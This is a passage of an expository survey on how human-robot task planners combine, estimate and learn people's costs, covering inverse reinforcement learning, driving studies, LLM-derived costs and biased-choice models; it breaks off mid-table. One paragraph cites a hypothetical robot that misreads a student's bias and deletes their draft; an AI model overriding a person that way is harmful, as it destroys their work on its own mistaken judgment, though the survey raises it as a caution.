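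A tree of possible plans needs a rule for combining their costs. In their talk *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2025) explain that HATP/EHDA scores each possible plan by its action costs, social costs, undesired states and undesired sequences. The planner takes the lowest cost where the robot has a choice and the average where the person does. Suppose that the final cost is 6 or 9 after one robot action, depending on what the person does, and 2 or 12 after another. The averages are 7.5 and 7, so the planner selects the second action. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024) built a planner for people who leave the room and miss some of the robot's actions, and it minimizes the highest possible cost instead. That rule favors the first action, because 9 is less than 12.

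A plain average treats all of the person's choices as equally likely. But the person's likes and dislikes affect what they choose as well as how much they mind the result. If the person reliably takes the lower-cost branch, the second action leads to a cost of 2, and both rules overestimate it.

*A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* (2024), by Favier and Alami, describes a planner that has the robot act at the same time as the person and fit in with whatever they decide, including doing nothing. The planner ranks several measures by priority instead of adding them together. These include the person's effort, how soon the person has nothing left to do, how soon the task is complete, and the effort of both agents. A lower-ranked measure matters only when plans tie on those above it.

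A planner that gives priority to minimizing Bob's effort would have the robot serve him his drink, because he then performs only one action. If it gives priority to ending his duties early, it would choose the shared plan, which frees him after five steps, whereas the serving plan requires him for the handover at step seven. The plan with the least work for Bob therefore also ends his duties latest, so "he wants to do less" is too vague a description of his preference.

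Ranking the measures avoids setting an exchange rate between effort and time, but with human effort ranked first, the planner would delay the drink by an hour to save Bob one step. The effort measure is itself a sum of action costs, so the planner still needs cardinal numbers for the person's actions.

The 2025 talk describes a user study in which 25 participants stacked coloured cubes with a simulated robot. One version of the robot let the person act first and adapted to their choice, while the other always took the initiative. Each scenario combined a preference, either to finish the task early or to be free early, with the robot's estimate of that preference. The two versions did not differ significantly when the estimate was right. When it was wrong, the task, or the participant's part in it, lasted significantly longer with the robot that took the initiative. Participants also found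 that robot significantly less accommodating. The scenarios appear to have assigned participants their preferences, so the study does not show that the planner can represent what people themselves want. It does suggest that errors in a cost function do less harm when the person can override the robot's plan by acting first.

*Optimal task and motion planning and execution for multi-agent systems* (2023), which comes from outside the laboratory, criticizes the earlier hierarchical planner for treating human preferences as social costs and leaving out throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. The newer ranking partly addresses this because a designer can put early completion first. In *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2026), a talk about this line of work, the aim is still for the robot to satisfy an estimate of the person's preferences as well as it can.

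### Hard cases for a sum of costs

People enjoy some actions less as they repeat them. Suppose Bob and a robot have ten pancakes to flip. Bob enjoys flipping the first, at a cost of 1, but each further pancake he flips costs him 0.5 more than the last. Waiting while the robot flips one costs him 2. If the planner uses a constant cost of 1, it assigns Bob all ten flips, which actually cost him 32.5. If it uses the average cost of 3.25, it assigns all ten to the robot, and Bob's waiting costs 20. The best plan has Bob flip two or three and the robot flip the rest, for a total cost of 18.5.

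No constant cost leads the planner to that division. The planner can still add up action costs if the state records how many pancakes Bob has flipped and the cost depends on that count. HATP's context-dependent costs allow this in principle, but the search becomes larger because the planner has to distinguish states that differ only in the count.

Other dislikes depend on who is present. Bob might not mind washing up when he is alone, at a cost of 1, but hate doing it while he has guests, at a cost of 5. If a no-op has a cost of 2, the robot should wash up when there are guests and leave it to Bob when there are none. If the robot isn't sure, and p is the probability that guests are present, the expected cost to Bob of washing up is 1 + 4p, which exceeds 2 when p is greater than one quarter. The robot needs to know that guests affect Bob's cost, but it only has to predict their presence well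 enough to tell whether p is above one quarter.

The robot itself may also cause the trouble. Patel and Chernova point out that the cost of a person's action depends on what both agents do, and they mention a robot that interrupts a call or gets in the way of someone in a hurry. Suppose a phone call costs Bob 1 in a quiet room and 8 while the robot is vacuuming. The planner then has to assign a cost to each pair of actions that happen in the same step, rather than to each action separately, and add up the costs of the pairs. The total is still a sum, but the designer has many more numbers to find, since twenty possible actions for each agent make 400 pairs.

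A preference about who does a job can be harder to represent than a dislike of the job. Suppose the delivery driver dislikes residential streets but insists on driving there, because children play in them and the driver doesn't trust the vehicle. The takeover rule would wrongly assign residential driving to the vehicle, since it costs more than a no-op. A designer might lower its cost to 1 so that the planner leaves it to the driver. But the three-segment residential route would then cost 3 instead of 12, and the planner would choose it over the motorway route at 8. The driver would end up in residential streets more often, despite disliking them as much as before.

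A better model keeps the cost at 4, because that is how unpleasant the driving is, and adds a separate constraint against the vehicle driving on residential segments. A penalty in the style of HATP may not be strong enough. With a penalty of 10 per trip, the vehicle would still take over on a trip with six residential segments, because the takeover saves 12. The planner would break the driver's rule on the trips with the most residential driving.

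HATP could already treat a spoken wish as a constraint in 2007. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, Bob says that he will get the glass and the robot should bring the bottle. The planner fixed those parts of the plan and searched for the rest. It found the same plan as before in 3.9 seconds instead of 16.5, because it had fewer possibilities to consider.

Recent systems differ in whether a person's stated preferences set costs or constrain the plan. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses a transcribed spoken request to set a preference-based cost. It also temporarily blocks robot activities that might conflict with what the person is doing, such as using a drawer that they may be about to put a screwdriver in. By contrast, MICoBot, the system in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative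 Manipulation* (2025), minimises effort subject to constraints from dialogue. If the person says which agent should do a step, the planner has to assign it to that agent. MICoBot gives human effort extra weight because human time and attention are worth more than the robot's.

A strict constraint can leave the planner with no plan. If the driver falls ill halfway down a residential street, a vehicle forbidden to drive there cannot take them home. MICoBot's constraints change during the dialogue, and a similar arrangement would let the driver lift the ban by asking the vehicle to take over.

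## How a robot estimates a person's costs

A designer can invent costs of 1, 2 and 4 for an imaginary driver, but a robot that helps a real driver has to estimate that person's costs. It can ask the person, learn from their past choices, try out costs on a simulated person, or use a language model to turn a description of the person into costs.

### Asking questions

*Adapting robot task planning to user preferences* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras) describes a robot arm that puts a shoe on a seated person's foot. The arm brings the shoe to the foot, slides it on and lets go. It can make each movement at slow, medium or high speed, with or without announcing it first, so each movement has six versions. The planner has to find the version that suits the person.

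The robot asks how confident the person feels with it, from 0 to 10, and how comfortable they are, from 0 to 5, rather than how fast it should move. Canal and colleagues modelled these questions on the numerical scale that nurses use for pain, because they believe people find it easier to give a score. A *fuzzy inference system* then converts the scores into a preferred speed and a decision about announcements by applying if-then rules to overlapping categories. For instance, a confidence score of 5 might count as partly "unconfident" and partly "confident", so the system would blend the speeds from the two rules.

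Each version of a movement has a fixed cost, plus penalties if its speed or its announcements conflict with the inferred preferences. After the first answers, the robot raises the penalties on conflicting versions by a set amount C. It also changes its estimate of how likely each version is to succeed, since someone who dislikes a sudden movement may pull their foot away. If the original probability is P, the new one is

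P + (1 − P)/3 for versions that fit the person, and P − P/3 for the others

Bringing the shoe to the foot has an initial probability of 0.80, which rises to about 0.87 for versions that fit and falls to 0.53 for those that don't.

Once the shoe is on, the robot asks how satisfied the person is, from 0 to 10. A second fuzzy system combines this score with the earlier confidence score to give a feedback value f between −5 and 5. For every version that worked, the robot then sets

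new penalty = old penalty − C/f

Good feedback lowers the penalty and bad feedback raises it. Because the update divides by f, feedback of 1 lowers the penalty by C, but feedback of 5 lowers it by only C/5. Oddly, this means mild approval changes the costs five times as much as strong approval. The robot updates the probabilities of success separately, by counting outcomes, because a movement can fail for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences.

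Canal and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. In the hardest case, the first answers suggested someone who wanted quick, silent movements, but the simulated user accepted only slow, announced ones. With satisfaction scores alone, the robot got stuck because it kept choosing movements that fitted the wrong description. Combining the scores with counts of successes and failures corrected the error fastest. The counts alone also worked, but more slowly, and the robot kept switching to and from the right plan. The adjustment based on the first answers slowed the correction in this case, though it helped when those answers were right.

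These users rejected every movement that didn't match their preferences exactly, which real people would not do. A trial on a real robot arm showed that the system could run but did not test whether the costs were right for anyone. The designer still has to choose C, so the answers determine which versions get a penalty but not how large it is.

A question about time could supply the size. In Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues, in *Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios with Heterogeneous Costs and Durations*, the planner minimises

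α × makespan + (1 − α) × total action cost

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. If an action costs x, the person would rather the plan took x(1 − α)/α longer than do that action. Suppose that α is 0.2 and time is in minutes, so that one unit of cost is worth four minutes. If Bob would let the housework run 12 minutes longer to avoid mopping, then mopping costs him 3. A robot could simply ask him for the 12, although people may not know their own answer to such a question until they are holding the mop.

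### Learning from choices

Bob's past choices may be a better guide. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the costs a person acts on from the choices they make. It reverses ordinary planning, which uses costs to find a route, by starting with routes and looking for costs that would explain them.

Many sets of costs explain the same behaviour. If every road costs zero, for example, then every route is optimal, including whichever one the driver took. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no sensible costs that make all of their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by predicting a probability for each route instead of a single best one. Their method requires the predicted routes to match the observed ones on average, for instance in miles of motorway and number of left turns. Among all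 the probability distributions that do so, it picks the one that adds no further preferences, which is the one with the greatest *entropy*, or spread. The result, written with costs instead of rewards, is

P(route) = e^(−cost(route)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all the routes considered, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route's cost is a weighted sum of its features, such as its miles of each road type. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and a route becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises.

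A small example shows how costs come out of choices. Suppose a driver can take eight motorway segments or three residential ones and takes the motorway on nine trips out of ten. Let m be the cost of a motorway segment and r the cost of a residential one. Under the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the difference in cost, so

3r − 8m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This is one equation with two unknowns. On another regular trip, the driver chooses between ten motorway segments and three residential ones, and takes each route half the time. The two routes must then cost the same, so 3r = 10m. Solving the two equations gives m ≈ 1.1 and r ≈ 3.7. The driver will accept about 3.3 motorway segments to avoid one residential segment, a ratio that a planner can't get from the statement "I prefer motorways".

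The ratio of the two costs is more informative than their size. If the driver had taken the motorway on the first trip 99 times out of 100, with the second trip unchanged, m would be 2.3 and r would be 7.7. The ratio would be the same, but both costs would have doubled because the driver chose more consistently. This doubling does not show that the driver hates residential streets twice as much.

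### Three studies of real drivers

*Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)* (Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz, 2006) reported one of the first attempts to personalise routes with real driving data. It used GPS records of 2,517 journeys by 102 people in the Seattle area, each of whom carried a receiver in the car for two weeks. On average, drivers took the fastest route on only 35% of journeys, even when the researchers estimated the speed of each road from real traffic at that time of day.

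For each journey, TRIP divides the time of the fastest route by the time the driver took, without modelling why a driver takes longer. If the fastest route takes 16 minutes and the driver took 20, the ratio is 0.8. Ziebart and colleagues explain that TRIP then treats roads the driver has used before as quicker than they are, according to how much inefficiency that driver accepts. If it simply multiplied by the ratio, a familiar road that takes 100 seconds would count as 80. Letchner and colleagues report that TRIP's routes matched the ones drivers chose more closely than routes from planners with fixed rules did.

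The method assumes that drivers prefer the route they took to any other they could have taken. Letchner and colleagues think there are few exceptions, because the drivers were locals in familiar areas, but some exceptions are hard to spot. A parent who takes a detour to drop a child at school may stop for only a few seconds, which looks like slow traffic in the GPS record. TRIP splits a journey if the car stays still for more than five minutes or drives in a loop, but if it misses the stop, it treats the detour as the route the parent prefers. A driver who wrongly believes the detour is faster leaves the same record.

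TRIP's discounts apply only to roads the driver has already used. Ziebart and colleagues learned costs for kinds of road, so their estimates also apply to roads that nobody in the data has driven. They used about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403. They described each route with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

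To test the costs, they gave each model the start and end of a trip and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took:

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Junction by junction, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

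The maximum-margin model is fitted by finding costs that make the driver's route better than every alternative by a clear margin, which works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The junction model assigns probabilities to individual turns instead of whole routes. If one of three equally good routes splits off at the first junction and the other two divide later, it gives the first a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. It beat the junction model by a statistically significant margin, but only by about one percentage point of distance. But maximum margin beat the fastest route by 2.9 points of distance, and maximum entropy beat maximum margin by 3.5, so the choice of method mattered about as much as learning costs at all.

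Ziebart and colleagues converted the costs into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. A mile of interstate then has a cost of about 55 seconds, and a mile of a road type with twice the weight has a cost of about 111, whatever its speed limit. The model also adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalizes routes with many short roads. Using seconds lets a planner compare these costs with waiting time or the robot's own delays.

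These costs describe the taxi drivers as a group. Ziebart and colleagues say that observing one person would be enough to personalise them, but they didn't test that. The features also left out the weather and the time of day. If a driver avoids a steep road only in winter, the model can't represent that and attributes the avoidance to the road's other features. *Navigation Made Personal* (2016) estimated a separate cost function for each driver from GPS records. Its method can handle a road network the size of a continent and run on the car's own navigation device, so the driver's location data need not leave the car.

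The largest study covers Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) worked with hundreds of millions of road states and recorded trips, more than earlier methods could handle. They therefore compressed the road network, split the computation by region and developed an algorithm that trades accuracy against computing time by changing how far ahead it plans. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports a 16–24% relative improvement in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. For example, a share of 50% would have risen to between 58% and 62%.

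This is strong evidence that learned costs predict drivers' routes at scale, but it has two limits for a helpful robot. The trips were anonymous, so a better average match doesn't show that the costs suit any particular driver. And if some drivers were following Google Maps directions, a match partly reflects their compliance with those directions.

### Comparisons and corrections

A robot with no record of a person's past choices can show the person two plans and ask which they prefer. The same formula applies, with only two options. If Bob picks the first plan in four out of five similar comparisons, the formula puts its cost ln 4, or about 1.4, below that of the second. Each answer gives the robot little information, but the robot can choose pairs that settle what it most needs to know.

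People can also correct a robot physically. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup high above a table and Bob pushes its arm down. The robot can treat the new path as lower in cost than its own and adjust its weights on the features that differ between the two paths, in this case height. If the push also brings the cup closer to a laptop, the robot may wrongly infer that Bob likes cups near laptops.

### Why routes can't give the cost of a no-op

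In all three driving studies, the person drove the whole way, so the records contain no information about whether they would rather have let the vehicle drive. For the driver with m ≈ 1.1 and r ≈ 3.7, the vehicle should drive everywhere if a no-op costs 0.5, only on the residential part if it costs 2, and never if it costs 5. All three values fit the driver's past routes equally well, because none of those routes contains a no-op.

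Relative helpfulness has a similar problem. If going out has a cost k, every route to the same destination includes k in its cost. The formula multiplies each route's e^(−cost) by the same factor, e^(−k), which cancels when the robot divides by Z. A driver who dreads going out can therefore leave the same records as one who loves it. Relative helpfulness divides the saving by the total cost of acting alone, which includes k, so the robot can't calculate it from these records without an assumption about k.

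A robot can estimate the cost of a no-op only from choices in which doing nothing is an option. A partly self-driving vehicle could record when its driver switches the system on. If the driver hands over control on 80% of residential segments, the same formula gives r − n = ln 4, and with r ≈ 3.7 the no-op cost n is about 2.3. This assumes that the driver is as consistent about handing over control as about choosing routes. It also treats distrust of the vehicle as dislike of sitting idle, so a driver who likes sitting idle but doesn't trust the software would appear to have a high no-op cost.

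The question about extra time is more direct, because Bob's answer of 12 minutes measures mopping against time passing, which is roughly the comparison a planner requires. The robot would have to tell him what he could do in those 12 minutes, since standing by with a bucket is worse than reading on the sofa.

### Trying costs on a simulated person

Collecting choices from people who work with robots is slow, and a new user has made none. Izquierdo-Badiola, Alenyà and Rizzo, at the robotics institute IRI in Barcelona, therefore tried to learn the first set of costs in simulation. In their paper *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration*, the simulated person has five attributes, partly borrowed from role-playing games: knowledge, dexterity, strength, focus and vitality. Each is bad (0.1), fair (0.5) or good (1), so there are 3⁵ = 243 types of person.

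Each type of action has weights for how much it depends on each attribute. The probability of success is the sum of each attribute multiplied by its weight. For illustration, suppose that carrying a heavy box has weights of 0.3 each for strength and vitality, 0.15 each for knowledge and dexterity, and 0.1 for focus. A strong, energetic person who is fair at everything else succeeds with a probability of 0.80. If they are tired and their vitality drops to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.53.

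An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the costs:

1. It generates a group of candidate cost sets, each with one cost for every action type.
2. For each set, a planner produces a joint plan and the simulator determines which of its actions succeed.
3. The algorithm scores the set by whether the plan succeeds, how long it takes, how large the costs are and whether actions that are more likely to succeed have lower costs.
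4. It keeps the best sets, combines and varies them, and repeats the process.

For two of the simulated people, the learned costs were in the expected order, lowest for the actions most likely to succeed. This is weak evidence that the search discovered anything, because the scoring rule already rewards that order. A run took about 190 minutes on average, so a single computer would need about 32 days to cover all 243 types, although it could do this before the robot met anyone.

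The learned costs also depend on how the designer weights the scoring rule. In a cooking task, the simulated person didn't know which ingredients to choose. The costs learned with most of the weight on success produced a 180-second plan that worked, while putting most of the weight on speed led to a 100-second plan in which the person chose the ingredients and failed.

To check the simulator, Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues described four fictional people to 40 survey participants and asked which two of four household or workshop jobs each fictional person would prefer. The answers matched the jobs with the highest simulated success rates in 84% of cases. Random answers would have matched about half the time if each choice counts separately, so the simulator captures something about how people think ability relates to preference. But participants were guessing a stranger's preferences from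 a list of abilities, and many people dislike jobs they are good at, such as ironing.

*Planning Interactions as an Event Handling Solution*, by Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, makes the same substitution. It includes terms for the person's lack of knowledge, motivation and capacity in the cost of an action. When the simulated person gets distracted, their motivation cost rises sharply, and the robot takes over all the work unless it can do something to motivate them. The cost serves its purpose of preventing failure, but it doesn't measure whether the distracted person wanted to be relieved of the job.

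### Reading a description

Someone with a bad back could also just tell the robot. Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues, in *PlanCollabNL* (2024), use GPT-3, an early large language model, to turn such a remark into costs. If a person says, "Let's tidy up the kitchen. By the way, I have back pain today", the system proceeds as follows:

1. The language model breaks the request into specific subgoals, such as a clean floor or a spoon in the drawer. The system discards any that the robot's planner can't represent or that the model judges not to make sense.
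2. The model reads the remark about back pain and lists the subgoals that this person should preferably take on or avoid.
3. The system raises the person's cost for each subgoal to avoid. For a subgoal they should take on, it raises the other agent's cost.
4. An ordinary planner finds a plan with a low total cost.

The language model never writes the plan, so a mistake about back pain can cause a poor division of labour but not an action the planner doesn't recognise. The whole process took 4.7 seconds on average.

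In the third step, if Bob says he loves to cook, the system raises the robot's cost for cooking instead of lowering Bob's, because lowering Bob's could make it negative and the planner can't handle negative costs. The planner will then tend to leave the cooking to Bob, as he would want, but the model doesn't record that he enjoys it. If the planner counted only Bob's costs, his remark would have no effect.

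Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested the system on 28 descriptions in four situations each (112 cases) and compared its output with answers they had prepared. It found the right subgoals to favour in 84% of cases and the right ones to avoid in 86%. The many cases in which the right answer was "none" raise these averages, because the system scored at least 96% on them. It scored 71–77% when it had to pick out particular subgoals. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors.

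A better language model would not by itself ensure that penalties are the right size. The system labels a subgoal as one to favour or avoid and then applies a penalty, 100 in the paper's example. "I'd rather not get wet" and "I have back pain" can therefore add the same amount to the cost of mopping. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues acknowledge that finding good values needs more research and suggest using their evolutionary method. That method would base the penalty on the simulated person's ability, even when the remark was about a preference.

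*From Vague Instructions to Task Plans* (2025) says that interest in language models grew because older learning methods need engineering for every new task and setting. It cites SayCan, an earlier system in which a language model proposes subtasks and the system ranks them by whether the robot can do them, not by what the person would like. PlanCollabNL and the 2026 system for dynamic role allocation both turn a person's remarks into costs. MICoBot treats them as constraints instead, so it doesn't need an arbitrary number for a remark such as "you do the mopping".

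### How the methods compare

The percentages above don't show which method is best, because each study measured something different. Matching a taxi route, guessing a fictional person's favourite chore and picking out the jobs that would hurt someone's back are not equally hard. The methods can still be compared by what they need and how they tend to fail:

| Method | Data needed | Burden on the person | Typical error |
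|---|---|---|---|
| Rating questions | Two scores at the start and one after each task | Small but repeated | The rules misread what a score implies |
| Question about extra time | One answer per action | Some thought for each answer | The person misjudges what they would accept |
| Past choices | About 25 journeys per driver in TRIP, far more in group models | None, apart from lost privacy | An errand, a mistake or a missing feature looks like a preference |
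| Comparisons and corrections | Many pairs of plans, or pushes on the arm | Attention or physical effort | The robot credits the wrong difference |
| Simulation | A model of abilities and a reading of the person's current state | None at first | Ability stands in for preference |
| Description | A sentence or two | One remark | The system penalises the wrong job, or by an arbitrary amount |

A robot that has just met someone has no past choices to learn from, so it must start with questions, a description or a simulation. In the shoe-fitting tests, adjusting to the first answers slowed the correction when those answers were wrong, which suggests that the robot should not trust its starting estimate too much. For the delivery driver, the vehicle could sensibly start with a remark from the driver that they dislike residential streets and one question about how much longer a trip they would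 accept to avoid them. It could then refine the cost ratio between road types from the routes the driver takes, and the cost of a no-op from the times they hand over the wheel.

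## Human biases: when to predict them and when to plan by them

Two drivers make the same trip every morning. The motorway takes 12 minutes and the residential streets take 9, yet both drivers take the motorway. The first only wants to arrive soon, but wrongly believes that the residential route takes 15 minutes. The second knows both times and dislikes residential streets so much that driving through them is as bad as five extra minutes on the road. In minutes, their costs are:

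| | Motorway | Residential, as the driver sees it | Residential, with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Second driver | 12 | 14 | 14 |

If someone tells both drivers the true times, the first switches to the residential route and the second doesn't. The first driver therefore has a bias and the second has a preference. A robot that learns costs only from their routes would conclude that both dislike residential streets.

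While the drivers are at the wheel, the robot only has to predict them, and the same prediction works for both. The difficulty starts when the vehicle chooses the route. For the first driver, it could assign the residential route a cost of 15, which is planning by the bias, or a cost of 9. Freedman and colleagues include biases among the things human-centric costs could reflect, but they don't discuss this choice.

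### Models of biased choice

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose partly at random. In the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(−θ × cost). This is the formula for learning from routes with a coefficient θ added. At θ = 0 the person chooses entirely at random, and as θ grows they choose the lowest-cost option more reliably.

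For any value of θ, the model makes the lowest-cost option at least as likely as any other. With the true costs of 12 and 9, it can't give the first driver more than a 50% chance of taking the motorway. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that the model's closest match to a person who reliably picks the worse option is an even split. To fit the first driver's behaviour, a robot using the model has to change the costs, so it wrongly infers that the driver dislikes residential streets.

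By modelling a person's false beliefs, the robot can keep the true costs and still predict the choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who assigns a probability to each way the world might be, chooses by expected value under those probabilities, and updates them after each observation. If the first driver is 90% sure that the residential route takes 15 minutes and otherwise expects 9, its expected time is 14.4 minutes, so they take the motorway. The driver therefore doesn't make the one trip through the streets that would correct the belief.

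Evans and colleagues also model *time inconsistency*, in which people make plans and later abandon them. They use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. This explains why someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café and passes a doughnut shop. Suppose the café is worth 8 to her, the doughnuts are worth 4, and k is 1. At home, the doughnuts are four steps away and count as 4/5, or 0.8, while the café is six steps away and counts as 8/7, or 1.14, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts count as 4 and the café, two steps further on, counts as 8/3, or 2.67, so she goes in for doughnuts.

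Alice is "Naive" because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has the same tastes but is "Sophisticated", meaning she predicts her own weakness. She knows the short route ends in doughnuts, which count as 0.8. An eight-step detour to the café counts as 8/9, or 0.89, so she takes it.

Evans and colleagues then used the model to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience together from three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought that the person preferred the café. The match shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like an onlooker's. It doesn't show that either is right, because the traveller was fictional and had no preference to check.

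### Distorted risk

People also make systematic choices about risk that noisy rationality can't reproduce. Kwon and colleagues gave a robot a model from behavioural economics, *cumulative prospect theory*, which describes how people distort both rewards and probabilities. The theory works with rewards, so higher is better here. It first turns each reward R into a perceived value:

v(R) = R^α if R ≥ 0, and −λ(−R)^β if R < 0

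The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1. Below 1, they make a difference between two large amounts feel smaller than the same difference between two small ones. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. A second function distorts probabilities:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

This formula applies to gains, and the one for losses, w⁻, is the same with δ in place of γ. When γ and δ are below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

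The theory is "cumulative" because it applies these functions to the chance of doing at least this well, instead of to each outcome separately. The weight of a gain is

π = w⁺(chance of doing at least this well) − w⁺(chance of doing better)

For a loss, the weight is w⁻(chance of doing at least this badly) − w⁻(chance of doing worse). Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1, multiply each by the perceived value of its outcome and add the results. They put this total into the noisily rational formula in place of the expected reward.

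Their cup-stacking task shows the effect. A person and a robot arm build one of two towers. The stable one earns 20 points and never falls. The unstable one earns 105 points but collapses 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 21. With θ = 1, noisy rationality predicts that 73% of people will build the unstable tower.

Now suppose that α and γ are both 0.8 (illustrative values, not ones that Kwon and colleagues report). The perceived value of 20 points is 11.0, and of 105 points, 41.4. The person treats the 20% chance as 24%, which makes the unstable tower worth 10.0. Overweighting the probability favours the unstable tower, but shrinking the value of the large prize has a greater effect. With θ = 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will build the stable tower.

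Kwon and colleagues first tested the theory on driving decisions. Thirty people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for a late return. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants received no figure, the exact probability, or a record of what had happened to earlier cars. They answered both with and without an 8-second limit.

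Most people stopped in every condition, although accelerating had the better expected reward when the light rarely turned red. Kwon and colleagues measured each model's error as the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better. The average was −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for noisy rationality. Prospect theory did better only in the 5% condition, and the models did equally well when stopping was the right choice. When one option was far better, people chose it 93% of the time, so prospect theory is useful mainly for predicting close decisions.

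In an online version of the cup task with 50 people, most chose the stable tower, and the errors were −8.7 and −1.3. Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm, and they built the stable one in 75% of trials. The robot with the noisily rational model predicted that they would build the other tower and kept reaching for cups that people wanted. The robot with the prospect theory model chose cups that helped with the stable tower. With this robot, teams finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants rated it significantly more efficient, though their preference for working with it was not quite statistically significant.

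This is good evidence for predicting how people respond to risk, although the laboratory sample was small and the robot already knew the points and the odds. It is less clear whether the participants were making a mistake. Giving up one expected point to avoid an 80% chance of nothing is a reasonable choice for someone who dislikes gambling. Kwon and colleagues asked the laboratory participants to maximise their points, so a mistake is more plausible there. But those participants had already built ten practice towers, and most people in the driving study still stopped after reading that the chance of a red light was 5%. Unlike the first driver, they had the facts and didn't change their choice.

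### Why behaviour alone can't separate the two

It is tempting to think that a robot with enough data could work out which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's errors. The robot sees only the behaviour, and many pairs explain it. For someone who always takes the motorway, these include:

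| What the person wants | How they choose | Route that would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid residential streets | Pick the best route | Motorway |
| To arrive soon | Pick the best route, using a wrong travel time | Residential |
| Nothing in particular | Take the motorway whatever they want | Either |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Pick the best next action | Motorway |
| To avoid the motorway | Always pick the worst route | Residential |

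The first step of the argument is that a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if the robot knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

A robot cannot rule out the silly explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and the silly ones are barely longer than this minimum. "They want nothing and just do this" needs only a few lines of code beyond the description of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the last row, adds little more than two minus signs.

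A sensible explanation needs more information, because it has to record which errors people make and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that sensible ones are more complex. The problem of reversed wants doesn't depend on that informal argument, and it is serious on its own, because a robot that got the sign wrong would aim for whatever the person likes least.

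Telling the two drivers the travel times separates them only if the robot assumes that such a fact changes beliefs and leaves desires alone. Without this assumption, the robot could explain the first driver's switch as a taste for residential streets that appears whenever someone mentions travel times. People reject that explanation because they make the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative assumptions*. They think that people share many of them, which is why people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

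The argument applies to scoring outcomes, not to predicting what people will do. The robot in the proof already predicts the person perfectly, but those predictions don't establish what would be good for that person.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to make the assumptions explicit. Economists have long estimated preferences from choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that both economists and machine-learning researchers assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Methods that only imitate or summarise behaviour don't need this assumption, but they can't show whether a change would leave people better off.

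However, a robot that assumes the wrong bias can do harm. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

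Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people who moved around small grids towards rewards. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the researchers then worked backwards to what they wanted. The table shows how much of the available reward a robot could collect by planning with the inferred wants, averaged over all 12 kinds:

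| What the method assumed | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
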